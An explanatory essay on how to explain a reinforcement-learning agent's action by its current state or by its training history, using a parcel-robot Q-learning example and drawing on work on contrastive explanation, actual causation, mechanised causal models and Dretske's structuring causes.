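# Explaining an agent's action by its training history: causes in the state and causes in the policy

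## An agent, its policy and the question why it acted

Reinforcement learning trains programs to act by trial and error. The program tries something and receives a numerical score for the result. A learning procedure then adjusts the program so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Engineers have used it to train programs that play video games, robots that move about and, more recently, large language models.

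When such a program does something puzzling, the explanation can lie in the situation it was in, or in the rule of behaviour it had acquired and the training that produced that rule. The difference affects how to fix the problem. If a delivery robot takes a longer route because its sensor registered a dry floor as wet, someone should fix the sensor. A new sensor will not help if the robot takes that route because of something that happened in training.

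### States, actions and policies

The *agent* is the system that acts. Its *state* consists of the current input and any memory it carries, which are all that its action can depend on. An *action* is one of the options available to the agent in that state, and a *reward* is the number it receives afterwards. The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. *Training* is the process that changes the policy based on experience, and an *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish.

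Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, shows this process at its barest. In its simplest form, the tabular one, it keeps a table with one number for every pair of state and action. The number is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action in that state. After each action, training corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

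Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, and Q(s, a) is the table's estimate for that pair. The reward that followed is r, the new state is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the largest estimate in the table for any action a′ available there. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The expression in brackets is the error, which is what the action now appears to be worth minus the old estimate. The step size α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error is added to the entry. If α is 0 the agent learns nothing, and if it is 1 the new value completely replaces the old estimate.

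The table determines a policy, which is to take the action with the highest entry in each state. Training usually has the agent occasionally try an action that looks worse, because it would otherwise never learn how good the other actions are.

### A robot at two junctions

Suppose a robot carries parcels through a building and comes to a junction, J, where it can take a shortcut or a detour. Every episode ends after that choice, so there is no next state and the γ term is zero. With a step size of 0.5, each update moves the estimate halfway towards the reward. All entries start at 0, and the robot passes through J five times in training.

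| Trip | Action | Reward | Calculation | New estimate for that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shortcut | +10 | 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) | 5 |
| 2 | detour | +6 | 0 + 0.5 × (6 − 0) | 3 |
| 3 | shortcut | +10 | 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) | 7.5 |
| 4 | detour | +6 | 3 + 0.5 × (6 − 3) | 4.5 |
| 5 | shortcut, with a fall | −20 | 7.5 + 0.5 × (−20 − 7.5) | −6.25 |

After training at J, the entries are −6.25 for the shortcut and 4.5 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. (The three shortcut rewards average 0, but the entry is well below that because a step size of 0.5 gives the latest reward half of all the weight.) The same robot also trains at another junction, K, where its log has the same first four trips and no fall. The entries there end at 7.5 for the shortcut and 4.5 for the detour, so the robot takes the shortcut.

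After training stops, the table stays fixed while the robot works. The same is usually true of much larger systems. Turner (2023), in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, describes how a learning process changes the parameters of a neural network such as GPT-4 and then ends. The trained network, together with a fixed way of sampling from its outputs, maps observations to probabilities over outputs. That mapping is the policy. Some systems keep learning while in use, but Turner sets these aside. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, contrast online learning, where the agent's own new experience keeps updating the policy, with offline learning, where the policy is trained on a previously collected dataset and used only afterwards. If the robot kept learning at J, anyone explaining one of its choices would have to say which version of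 the table it had used.

Turner mainly objects to calling a trained network an "agent". The word suggests that the network plans and pursues goals, but we have to examine the network to find out whether it does either. Turner compares the habit to a detective who starts calling one of the suspects "criminal". A reviewer of the post agreed with the point but thought it was overdone. One definition the reviewer likes says that an agent learns a model of its surroundings, uses the model to plan towards a goal, and carries out the plan. By that definition, the learning algorithm, including the training procedure, is much closer to being an agent than the finished policy is.

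Distinguishing the agent from its policy also helps when explaining an action. "The robot learned to avoid the shortcut" is true of the whole system while its training procedure is running. The finished table doesn't learn and has no record of the fall. Its value for the shortcut at J is −6.25, which a single reward of −12.5 would also have produced. Evidence of the fall would be in the training log, if anyone kept one.

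### Why the detour?

We can explain why the robot took the detour by saying that it was at J or that it had once fallen there. Both explanations are true, and they seem to conflict only when we don't specify what the questioner is comparing the detour with.

Explanations are mostly comparative in this way. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, draws on his earlier survey of more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Perhaps the survey's most important finding was that people ask "why P rather than Q?", not just "why P?", though they often leave Q unspoken. P is called the *fact*, and Q, which did not happen, is the *foil*. The bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but not why he robbed at all. The survey itself, *Explanation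 in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened the door because she was hot. That explains why she did not leave it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot was a reason for either.

Miller separates two forms of contrastive question, and both can be asked about the robot. "Why the detour rather than the shortcut?" concerns one situation and a foil that never occurred. The robot is at J throughout, so "because it is at J" is about as useful as "she was hot" to someone standing at J and watching it. This person wants to know what made the detour's 4.5 higher than the shortcut's −6.25, which was the fall. "Why the detour here and not at K?" compares two choices that the robot really makes. Following the philosopher Petri Ylikoski, Miller calls the second event a *surrogate*, because it did happen, only elsewhere.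 The robot uses the same table at both junctions, but the state is J in one case and K in the other, so the location is a proper answer.

This answer may not satisfy everyone. A questioner can go on to ask what is so special about J, and the answer to that has to mention the fall. Under the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, on which Miller builds, an answer must cite something that helped to cause P and that has no counterpart among the events leading to not-Q. The fall fits this condition exactly, because the log for J contains it and the log for K contains nothing like it. But the questioner is now also asking why the table has the entries it has, not just how the robot used them.

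Miller's scheme also covers a case in which the agent's location cannot explain why its actions differed. The two situations may involve different models, for instance because new data has refined a learning system between runs. Suppose the robot took the shortcut at J on Wednesday, using the table as it stood after trip 4, and the detour at J on Friday, using the table after trip 5. The state is J both times, so the actions differ because the policy changed, and only the fall explains that change.

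Dennis Temple argued that contrastive questions are not a separate kind, because "why P rather than Q?" is just the ordinary question "why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that the ordinary question requires a full account of both P and not-Q, whereas people can answer "rather than" questions with partial knowledge. Miller illustrates the reply with a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. Someone who knows only that the creature in the picture has four wings can explain why the program labelled it a bee rather than a fly, which has two, but could not list everything that led to the label "bee". Lipton's reply seems right, though it does not show that every question has an implicit foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose work the 2017 survey discusses, hold that some questions are about a plain fact, and that answering them requires tracing an unbroken causal chain over time. Someone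 who asks for the full history of how the robot came to avoid the shortcut may be asking such a question.

### Testing a causal claim

Every answer so far has used the word "because". A standard test for it, which comes from the law, is that A is a cause of B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, starts from this but-for test and applies it to *actual causation*. Actual causation concerns particular events, as in "David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year", rather than general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". The online note *Type and Token Causality* connects general claims with prediction and actual causation with looking back at past events, and it includes a warning that reasoning from the general claim to the particular case can go wrong. For example, "falls make robots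 avoid places" may be true even if this fall had nothing to do with this detour.

Policies often give probabilities rather than a single action, so the test needs a looser form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the philosopher David Lewis's version, in which one event depends on another if the first would have been much less likely without the second.

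To work out what would have happened, one needs a model in which to make the change. A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the values of others. Factors outside the model fix the starting conditions. To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a chosen value, leave every other equation alone and recompute. Intervening distinguishes causes from correlates. In Schulte and Poupart's example, visits to the doctor are correlated with illness, but making someone visit the doctor does not make them ill. They also distinguish questions asked in advance from hindsight queries, which start from a known outcome ("I failed to score; what if I had taken a shot?"). They argue that hindsight queries need a causal model even when the agent has gathered all its own data, because the observed frequencies alone do not determine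 the answers.

The robot can be modeled with three variables. L is its location, either J or K. F is 1 if its training included the fall at J and 0 if the log stopped after trip 4. A is its action, which is the detour if L is J and F is 1, and otherwise the shortcut. In the actual case, L is J, F is 1 and the robot takes the detour. If F were 0 and L were still J, the shortcut at J would keep its 7.5 and the robot would take it. If L were K and F were still 1, the robot would also take the shortcut. The location and the fall therefore both pass the but-for test. Halpern gives an example with the same structure, in which a forest fire needs both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match, and every definition he considers counts both as causes. The theory of causation therefore doesn't require us to choose between "it is at J" and "it once fell there", and which one we give as the explanation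 depends on the question being asked.

The but-for test fails in some cases, many of which fit one of two patterns. One is *preemption*, in which one cause acts before a backup would have. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had not thrown, yet her throw plainly caused the shattering. To handle such cases, Halpern adds variables for whose rock hits the bottle and allows the test to hold some variables at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause. Billy's throw does not count, because Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle without it, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

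In 1973 Lewis had dealt with simpler cases, where the backup is cut off before it acts. He counted one event as a cause of another whenever a chain of events connects them and each event depends on the one before. The fall lowered an entry in the table, and the low entry led to the detour, so on Lewis's account the fall is a cause of the detour. This suits the way historians trace an event back through many steps. Some philosophers deny that the first event in such a chain is always a cause of the last.

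The other pattern is *overdetermination*, where each of two causes is sufficient. In a second version of Halpern's forest fire, the lightning and the match would each have burned the forest down alone. The forest would still have burned without one of them, so neither passes the but-for test. Each is a cause under the earlier definitions that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, but only part of the cause under his modified definition, which treats the two together as the cause. Intuitions differ here, and Halpern concedes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one; the most one can do is show that it is useful. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on the modified definition and tests its method on preemption and overdetermination. In its example of a refused loan, the applicant's gender is a cause of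 the refusal under this definition, but her credit score is not.

How much of this matters for reinforcement learning is debatable. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024) considers preemption less relevant there because researchers usually model the environment so that each moment depends only on the one just before it. That is fair for a single step in an environment, but a training log covers many steps and contains repeated events, so a log with two bad falls could easily have the same structure as the second forest fire.

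All these verdicts depend on the model, including the choice of its variables. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl point out that one event can count as a cause of another in one model but not in a closely related one. They consider this an advantage because it shifts the dispute to which model better represents what people want to reason about. A model of the robot with variables for its location and its action, but none for the fall, can identify only the location as a cause of the detour.

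## Causes in the state and causes in the policy

The robot took the detour because it was at J and because it had once fallen there. These causes act at different points, and the difference holds for any agent with a learned policy. Training produces the policy, and the policy then turns the current state into an action:

π = T(D, R, z)

a = π(s)

T is the training procedure, D is the data it used (the states the agent met and the actions it tried), and R is the rewards that followed. The random seed z fixes whatever the procedure leaves to chance, such as a neural network's starting parameters or when the agent tries an action that looks worse. The finished policy is π, and s and a are the state and the action, as before.

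A fact about the state s is a *state-based cause* of the action if changing that fact, while keeping the policy π the same, would have changed the action. A fact about π, or about the training that produced it, is a *policy-based cause* if changing that fact, while keeping s the same, would have changed the action. If the policy gives probabilities, Lewis's looser version of this test applies.

| | Robot at J | Robot at K |
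|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with the fall | detour | shortcut |
| Policy trained without the fall | shortcut | shortcut |

Only the state varies across the top row, and only the policy varies down the column under J. The action changes in both cases, so the detour has a cause in the state and a cause in the policy. It makes little sense to ask how much of the detour each cause produced, because neither produces any of it alone.

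At K, the robot takes the shortcut with or without the fall, so the fall didn't cause that action, even though it changed the policy. A training event can therefore be a policy-based cause of one action and irrelevant to another that the same policy chose.

Whether the fall caused the detour also depends on what we compare it with. Before trip 5 the shortcut's entry at J was 7.5, so a reward of r on that trip changes it to 3.75 + 0.5r, which is below the detour's 4.5 whenever r is less than 1.5. A successful trip, with a reward of 10, would have kept the robot on the shortcut, so the fall caused the detour in that comparison. The severity of the fall, which had a reward of −20, made no difference compared with a stumble, because a reward of −5 would also have sent the robot on the detour.

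The labels "state-based" and "policy-based" are descriptive. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) uses "state-based" for methods that explain an action by identifying important features of the state. "Policy-based" usually has an unrelated meaning in reinforcement learning, where it refers to algorithms that adjust a policy directly instead of first estimating the value of each action.

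### What "because of its policy" can mean

Someone who attributes the detour to the robot's policy may be describing what the policy does across many situations, including that it takes the detour every time at J. From this description we can tell that the detour was no accident and predict what the robot will do tomorrow. But it explains little, because it only generalises the fact we wanted to explain.

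An engineer who opens the table can be more specific and point to the shortcut's low entry. The engineer then knows what to edit, because raising that entry above the detour's 4.5 would send the robot back to the shortcut. Finding the equivalent of that entry in a large neural network is much harder.

A third kind of answer, from the training log, is that the robot fell on trip 5. This answer matters most to someone who is about to train another robot and wants it to behave differently.

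We can't reliably work backwards from one of these answers to another. The robot would behave exactly the same way at J if the shortcut entry were 4.4 instead of −6.25, so we can't tell what is in its table by watching it. We also can't tell from the table which training history produced it.

### Putting the policy into a causal model

A causal model can include the policy as one of its variables. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) does this with a mechanised structural causal model. Its *object-level variables* describe what happens in one run, such as the agent's location, action and reward. Each has exactly one *mechanism variable*, which specifies how it depends on other object-level variables. An action's mechanism variable is the policy, and a reward's is the rule by which the environment gives it out.

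The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can choose to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3, so a mouse that has learned the layout chooses right.

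Suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left in one episode, after the mouse has finished learning. This is an object-level intervention. The mouse can adapt only between episodes, so it goes right as usual. Now suppose the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1 in every episode. This is a mechanism intervention. The probabilities of getting the cheese by going left and by going right are swapped, and the mouse has time to learn this, so it starts going left.

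In this scheme, moving the robot to K for one trip is an object-level intervention that leaves its policy unchanged. Editing its table intervenes on the mechanism variable of its action, and changing the rewards throughout training affects the same variable indirectly. The mouse's choice has no state-based cause in its model because the mouse observes nothing before choosing.

Kenton and colleagues test what shapes a policy by varying one mechanism, holding every other variable fixed, and checking whether the policy changes. The mouse's policy responds to both how slippery the ice is and where the cheese usually is. A further test distinguishes the mouse's goal from the means to it. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese affects nothing else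 in the model, yet the policy still responds to where the cheese is, so they classify getting the cheese as the mouse's utility.

This leads to their definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat is a less clear case. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will behave as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only when considered together with its design process.

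For most reinforcement-learning systems, Kenton and colleagues classify the training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy if the environment were different. The finished policy is generally not an agent, since it does not change when the consequences of its actions do. This gives a precise reason for the view of Turner's reviewer that the learning algorithm is closer to being an agent than the policy it produces.

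Including mechanism variables can reveal causes that a diagram of one run would leave out. Everitt and colleagues proposed a content recommender that maximises predicted clicks, using a model of the user's original opinions to make the predictions. These predictions don't depend on how the content changes the user's opinions, so they concluded that the system had no incentive to influence those opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on how the user model was obtained. If engineers trained it on past clicks, it would reflect how earlier users' opinions shifted in response to recommendations. If those users had reacted differently, the predictions would have been different, and so would the recommender's policy.

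These models are limited when the question is about one particular training event. Kenton and colleagues infer a mechanism from many runs after learning has converged, and their proofs assume that agents choose the best available policy. Suppose the shortcut at J leads to a fall one time in ten. Its average reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, which is more than the detour's 6, so a robot that had learned the true averages would take the shortcut. The actual robot takes the detour because its only fall happened on its last trip, trip 5. The mechanised model can represent how rewards shape policies in general, but a model of this detour needs a variable for that trip.

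### Which causes existing methods look for

Drawing on earlier surveys, Wang and colleagues divide methods for explaining what reinforcement-learning agents do into three groups. Some highlight features of the state, some identify the parts of the reward that contributed most to a decision, and some approximate the whole policy with a simpler model such as a decision tree. Such a tree describes what the policy does across states, but it need not resemble the policy's internal workings, and it contains no record of the training.

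Their own method belongs to the state-based group. It starts from a policy that is already given and asks how much each feature of the state affected the action. One of their examples is a policy that decides how much to water a crop, based on humidity, crop weight and solar radiation. To measure the importance of humidity, they change it by a small amount δ and work out the new action. Importance is the size of the change in the action divided by δ:

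importance = |new action − actual action| / δ

Humidity affects the watering decision directly and also indirectly, by changing the weight of the crop, which the policy takes into account. Wang and colleagues use a causal graph to include both routes. They object that many earlier methods, including maps that highlight important pixels in an image, capture only the direct route or rely on correlation. Someone must supply the structure of the graph, but their method can learn the equations from recorded behaviour.

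When there are only a few possible actions, a small change in a feature may not be enough to switch from one to another. The feature's importance is then 0, the same as for a feature with no influence. Wang and colleagues therefore offer a second measure, based on how much the estimated value changes. This measure can overstate a feature's influence on the choice of action. Pests reduce the expected harvest however much water the crop gets, so they may affect the value of every action without affecting which one the policy chooses.

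In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) also assign credit to features of the state. They distinguish between the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes, which earlier work often conflated. A feature could have a large effect on how well an agent performs without affecting its choice of action, so an explanation of one need not explain the others.

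Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the result of a joint effort among the players. Each player's share is the average difference it makes on joining, taken over every possible order in which the players could join. In an example from Beechey and colleagues, two parties have 49 seats each in a parliament and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority, and none has one alone, so each gets a share of one third despite the difference in seats.

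The formula does not require the players to be features of the state. We could apply it to the robot with "being at J" and "having fallen at J" as the players, and score the result 1 if the robot takes the detour and 0 otherwise. The first player to join leaves the score at 0, because the robot still takes the shortcut, and the second raises it to 1. Averaged over both orders, each gets one half. Equal shares do not mean that the two facts are equally useful for fixing the robot. In Beechey and colleagues' method, only state features count as players, so the fall would be left out unless the state contained a record of it.

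In 2020, Madumal and colleagues instead used a causal model to explain actions through their consequences. Wang and colleagues describe such an explanation as a causal chain that starts from the action. For the robot, it might be "it took the detour because that delivers the parcel without a fall". The consequence lies in the future, so it can't have caused the choice. A prediction that the agent makes while choosing could have caused it, or the experience of similar consequences in training. The robot has only its table, so the cause was its experience in training.

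*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) separates state and policy most clearly among these methods. They study agents that compute a policy from a Markov decision process, which is a description of a task that includes its states, actions, rewards and *transition function*, the probability of each next state after each action. They build two causal models. One fixes the policy and lets the features of the state vary. The other fixes the state and lets the rewards, transition probabilities and values vary, and its equations are the ones used to compute the policy. A single graph could contain everything, but they say it would answer no additional questions and be slower to use.

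Their case study applies both models to one action. Another robot moves around a grid with four goals, knowing its position, the time left before it breaks down, and whether its square is normal, suitable for repairs or hazardous. On one square, it goes left. The model that varies the state identifies two causes, the robot's location and the fact that the square is normal, since on a repair square it would have stopped for repairs. For the same state and rewards, the model that varies the rewards identifies only one cause, the reward of −40 at the third goal.

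This second result comes from a flaw in the task. Each repair earns the robot +2, so it plans to keep getting repairs indefinitely and never visits the first or fourth goal. When Nashed and colleagues changed the repair reward to −1, the reward at the first goal also became a cause. They present this as an example of how an explanation can expose a badly specified objective. An explanation that used only features of the state would not have exposed it, because the flaw was in the rewards.

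Each cause also receives a responsibility score. The idea is that a factor gets 1 if changing it alone would change the action, 1/2 if one other factor would also have to change, and so on. The algorithm averages over many possible changes. The location scored 0.60 and the reward at the third goal scored 0.55. This difference does not show that the state mattered more than the policy, because each score comes from a model that holds the other kind of cause fixed.

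Changing a reward function is also different from changing an experience. Nashed and colleagues' agent calculates its policy from the stated rewards and probabilities, so these are policy-based causes even though the agent never experienced anything like a fall. A learning agent's policy depends on the rewards it actually received. Nashed and colleagues add that changing the world model is not a workable way to question a neural-network policy, because the network does not expose such a model in a form people can interpret. They compare eight explanation methods, sorting them by whether they deal with state features, rewards, transitions or future values. None of these is a record of training. Training-data attribution is the approach that looks for the experiences behind a decision.

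### Four cases on the boundary

If an agent has memory, a past event can cause its action without being a policy-based cause. Suppose the robot's table is fixed, but the robot keeps a list of places where it has fallen, and its policy is to avoid them. It falls at J on Monday and takes the detour on Tuesday. If someone had deleted J from the list overnight, the robot would have taken the shortcut with its policy unchanged. The entry is therefore a state-based cause, and Monday's fall acted through the state. The fall on trip 5, by contrast, acted through the policy because it changed the table.

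Wang and colleagues measure effects like that of Monday's fall, which they call temporal importance. For example, they calculate how today's humidity affects tomorrow's watering while the policy stays the same. We can still ask why the robot avoids places on its list. If it learned to do so, the answer is in its training, so Tuesday's detour also has a cause in the policy.

A language model that learns from its prompt is harder to classify. If a user gives it several English sentences with French translations, followed by a new English sentence, the model continues the pattern by translating the new sentence, although its parameters have not changed. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. The examples are part of the input, and different examples could have led to a different output with the same parameters, so the examples are a state-based cause under the definitions above.

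The examples are part of the state, because the state is defined as everything the action can depend on at the moment of acting. They could also be described as training data. If c is the examples and x is the new sentence, we can write the output as π(c, x), where the examples are part of the state, or as π_c(x), where the examples have selected a rule that the model then applies to x. These are the same function, so no test of the outputs can show that one description is correct and the other is not.

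Classifying the examples this way is also practical, because we can remove their effect on the next output by deleting them from the prompt. Once training has finished, deleting a document from the training set doesn't change the model, because the document's effect is already in the parameters. The model's general ability to pick up patterns from a prompt is part of its policy, and we would have to look at its training to explain where that ability came from.

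A planner may not store a table of actions. Suppose the robot works out what to do at each junction, using the rewards and an estimated risk of falling. If its estimate for the shortcut at J is one in three, the shortcut is worth 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0 and the detour is worth 6, so it takes the detour. If the estimate were one in ten, the shortcut would be worth 7 and the robot would take it. The robot still has a policy, since there is a definite action for every state, but it computes each action only when needed.

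The estimated risk of one in three is part of the policy if it is a setting that stays the same wherever the robot goes, like the transition probabilities in Nashed and colleagues' second model. If the robot revises the figure whenever it sees a wet floor, the current figure is part of its memory and therefore of the state. The same number could enter the same calculation in both cases, so to classify it we have to know what would change it while the robot is working.

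Finally, an agent may still be learning while it acts. Its policy then changes over time, so the action at time t is π_t(s_t). Suppose the robot continues training at J after trip 5 and takes the detour twice more. The detour's entry rises from 4.5 to 5.25 and then to 5.625. The robot then tries the shortcut twice as an experiment and gets +10 both times, which raises that entry from −6.25 to 1.875 and then to 5.9375, above the detour's. The fall was a policy-based cause of the two detours, but it no longer affects which action has the higher entry. The shortcut's entry would still be higher if the fall had never happened and the later trips had been the same.

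We could also treat the changing table as part of the robot's memory. Its policy would then be the permanent rule "take the action with the highest entry". This description is consistent, but it makes everything the robot has learned part of its state. To separate a learned policy from the state, we need a period when the policy stays fixed. Kenton and colleagues' mouse has one because it adapts only between episodes. If an agent also learns during an episode, one observation can affect both its next state and its next policy, so we have to apply the test to each action separately, using the parameters the agent had when it chose that action. The robot updates its table only after it has acted and received a reward, so each choice depends on just one version of the table.

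## Why an explanation reaches back to training

When the robot chooses at J, it uses only its location and its current table. The only remaining trace of its earlier fall is a number in that table. Yet "it once fell there" still seems a better answer to "why the detour?" than anything we could say about the junction. The philosopher Fred Dretske's account of causes helps to explain why.

### Triggering and structuring causes

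In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske (2004) distinguishes two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* is an event or condition that an effect regularly follows. A *structuring cause* is an event that causes a triggering cause to produce its effect. When someone moves a computer mouse and the cursor moves, the mouse's movement is the triggering cause. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, since without them the cursor would not have moved.

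Dretske set out this distinction in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate it with a garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the door's motor. That explains what triggered the door, but no further detail about the metal strip would explain why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps opening the door cools the house or lets the dog out, or perhaps somebody wired it up as a joke.

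Dretske treats behaviour as a process in which an internal state, C, causes a movement, M. If an experimenter pushes a rat's paw, the cause is outside the rat, so the movement is not the rat's behaviour. If the rat presses a lever when a light comes on, C is the brain state that the light produces and M is the movement of the paw. The light triggers this process, but why C causes M rather than some other movement is a separate question.

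Dretske's answer is learning. At first, some of the rat's internal states occur when the light is on, but none of them makes it press the lever. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. Food comes only when the light is on and the rat presses, so C gradually comes to cause M. This happens partly because C *indicates* the light, meaning roughly that the two reliably occur together. If the food had not depended on the light, C would not have come to cause M. Dretske adds that C now has the function of indicating the light and therefore represents it, which makes C a simple kind of belief.

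The robot fits the same pattern. Its arrival at J produces a sensor reading, which leads to the detour. The fall on trip 5 is a structuring cause because the same reading led to the shortcut until then. What the reading indicates also matters. Suppose the sensor gave the same reading at J and K, so that both junctions shared one pair of entries, and the robot made its four trips through K before its five through J. The entries would end at −5.3125 for the shortcut and 5.625 for the detour, and the robot would take the detour at both junctions. In fact, the reading the robot had when it fell occurs only at J, so the fall changed its behaviour only there.

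According to Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, a structuring cause contributes to its effect by producing a background condition that the trigger needs in order to work. Someone who connects a thermostat to a heater is a structuring cause of the heater coming on tonight, but a triggering cause of the connection itself. An event is therefore a structuring cause only in relation to a particular effect and background condition. In the same way, the fall was a triggering cause of the change in the table and a structuring cause of the detour.

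Dretske's two kinds of cause do not correspond exactly to state-based and policy-based causes. For the robot that kept a list of places where it had fallen, Monday's fall was a structuring cause of Tuesday's detour but acted through the state. The two distinctions correspond much more closely for an agent with no memory and a fixed policy.

Dretske's larger aim was to show that what a belief represents can help to explain behaviour, even though electrical and chemical events in the brain trigger that behaviour. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) recounts that many critics thought he had explained why one type of state causes one type of movement, but not how the content of a belief plays a part each time someone acts. This criticism is less of a problem for explanations that cite training. Without the fall, the robot would not have taken today's detour, so the fall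 is a cause of this particular action as well as of the robot's general tendency.

### Learning as a condition of agency

Some philosophers argue that a system that has never learned cannot act at all. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, calls this thesis "No Agency Without Learning". An agent needs control over what it does, so the mechanism that produces its actions must be its own. Räz argues that an agent comes to own that mechanism by learning.

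Räz's example is a small reinforcement-learning model that defends against an attacker in a simple game. The attacker shows a left or right arrow before each move, and the model has to block the move by going the same way. It has to learn how the arrows relate to the moves, through a learning rule that strengthens successful responses. Räz describes control as passing gradually from the designers to the model. He adds that being influenced by the past is necessary for learning but not enough for control.

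Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, tests Dretske's version of the idea on machine learning. On Dretske's criteria, an output is an action if an internal state correlates with a feature of the environment, the system learns to produce the output when in that state, and the correlation is part of the reason it learns to do so. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets these conditions. A state of its visual system correlates with the presence of red pellets, and the bird learned to peck when in that state because the pellets were good to eat.

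The image classifier AlexNet also meets them. During training, it received an image and assigned a probability to each of 1,000 categories. It then received the correct label, and the training procedure adjusted the network to make that label more likely. Eventually a pattern of activity that correlated with pictures of pandas would cause the output "panda" because of that correlation. Butlin doesn't think this makes AlexNet an agent because, like a heart, it performs a function without pursuing a goal.

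AlexNet learned by *supervised learning*, where the feedback gives the correct output for each input and the outputs don't affect later inputs. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward and the next state, which depends partly on the action. Butlin's example is DQN, which combined Q-learning with a neural network to play Atari games. Its updates use the γ term that was zero for the robot. Suppose γ is 1, the step size is 0.5, and every entry starts at 0 except one action's entry in a later state, which is 10. If an action gives no reward but leads to that state, its entry rises to 0.5 × (0 + 10 − 0) = 5 after one update. If an action gives an immediate reward of 4 and ends the episode, its entry rises only to 2. The system can therefore learn to prefer actions that lead to reward later. Butlin calls this sensitivity to *instrumental value*, and he requires it for agency.

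By this standard, our robot is not an agent. Butlin generally excludes systems that solve *bandit problems*, in which a system learns which option gives the most reward but its choices don't change the situation it faces next. The robot's episodes end after one choice, so it can't learn to use one action to reach a better state. It still meets Dretske's conditions, and the fall still explains its detour. We can also explain AlexNet's mistakes by its training, so training can explain what a system does whether or not the system is an agent.

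Butlin counts systems as agents even if they stop learning once training ends, because their outputs result from the right kind of learning. Kenton and colleagues generally do not. They disagree about the word "agent", but both views trace the policy back to training.

### The objection that only the present policy matters

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that training explains what a finished policy does. The argument has three premises and two conclusions:

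1. The action depends only on the current state and the policy.
2. Training affects the action only by producing the policy.
3. If the state and the policy are fixed, then, no change in the training history would change the action.
4. A fact explains an action only if changing it would change the action while the state and the policy stay fixed.
5. The training history therefore does not explain the action.

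Steps 1, 2 and 4 are the premises. The robot takes the detour because its table contains −6.25 and 4.5, and it would do the same if someone had typed those numbers in.

Dretske recognised a similar worry about beliefs and desires. *It Is What You Think* quotes his comparison with a brick that breaks a window. The brick comes from Hoboken, but this is irrelevant to why the window broke. The contents of our beliefs may be just as irrelevant to what we do.

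The first two premises are true of an agent that has stopped learning and carries no separate memory of its training. If the policy gives probabilities, the argument applies to the probability of the action. The fourth step is the weak one, because the same reasoning would rule out every link in a causal chain except the last as an explanation. When the robot turns, its program sends a command to the motors. With that command fixed, changing the location or the table would make no difference to how the wheels turn, so neither the state nor the policy would explain the turn. The command would not explain it either once we fixed the electric current in the motors.

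The but-for test has no such requirement. To find out what would have happened without the fall, we let the table change as it would have. Halpern's definition allows us to hold some variables at their actual values, as in the case of Suzy and Billy, but it does not require a cause to make a difference no matter which ones we hold fixed.

The brick does not support the objection either. Its origin is irrelevant because a brick from elsewhere would have weighed much the same. If the Hoboken factory made unusually heavy bricks, and an ordinary one would have bounced off the glass, the origin would help explain the broken window. The fall matters in the same way, because without it the table would have had different numbers.

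The objection also changes the question. Someone who asks why J leads to the detour is asking about the policy. If we take the policy as given, we can only reply that the policy maps J to the detour.

The objection does show that the history adds nothing to a prediction if we already know the policy and the state. An engineer who can read the table can work out what the robot will do at either junction without opening the log. The behaviour also did not require this particular history, since a different one could have produced the same table.

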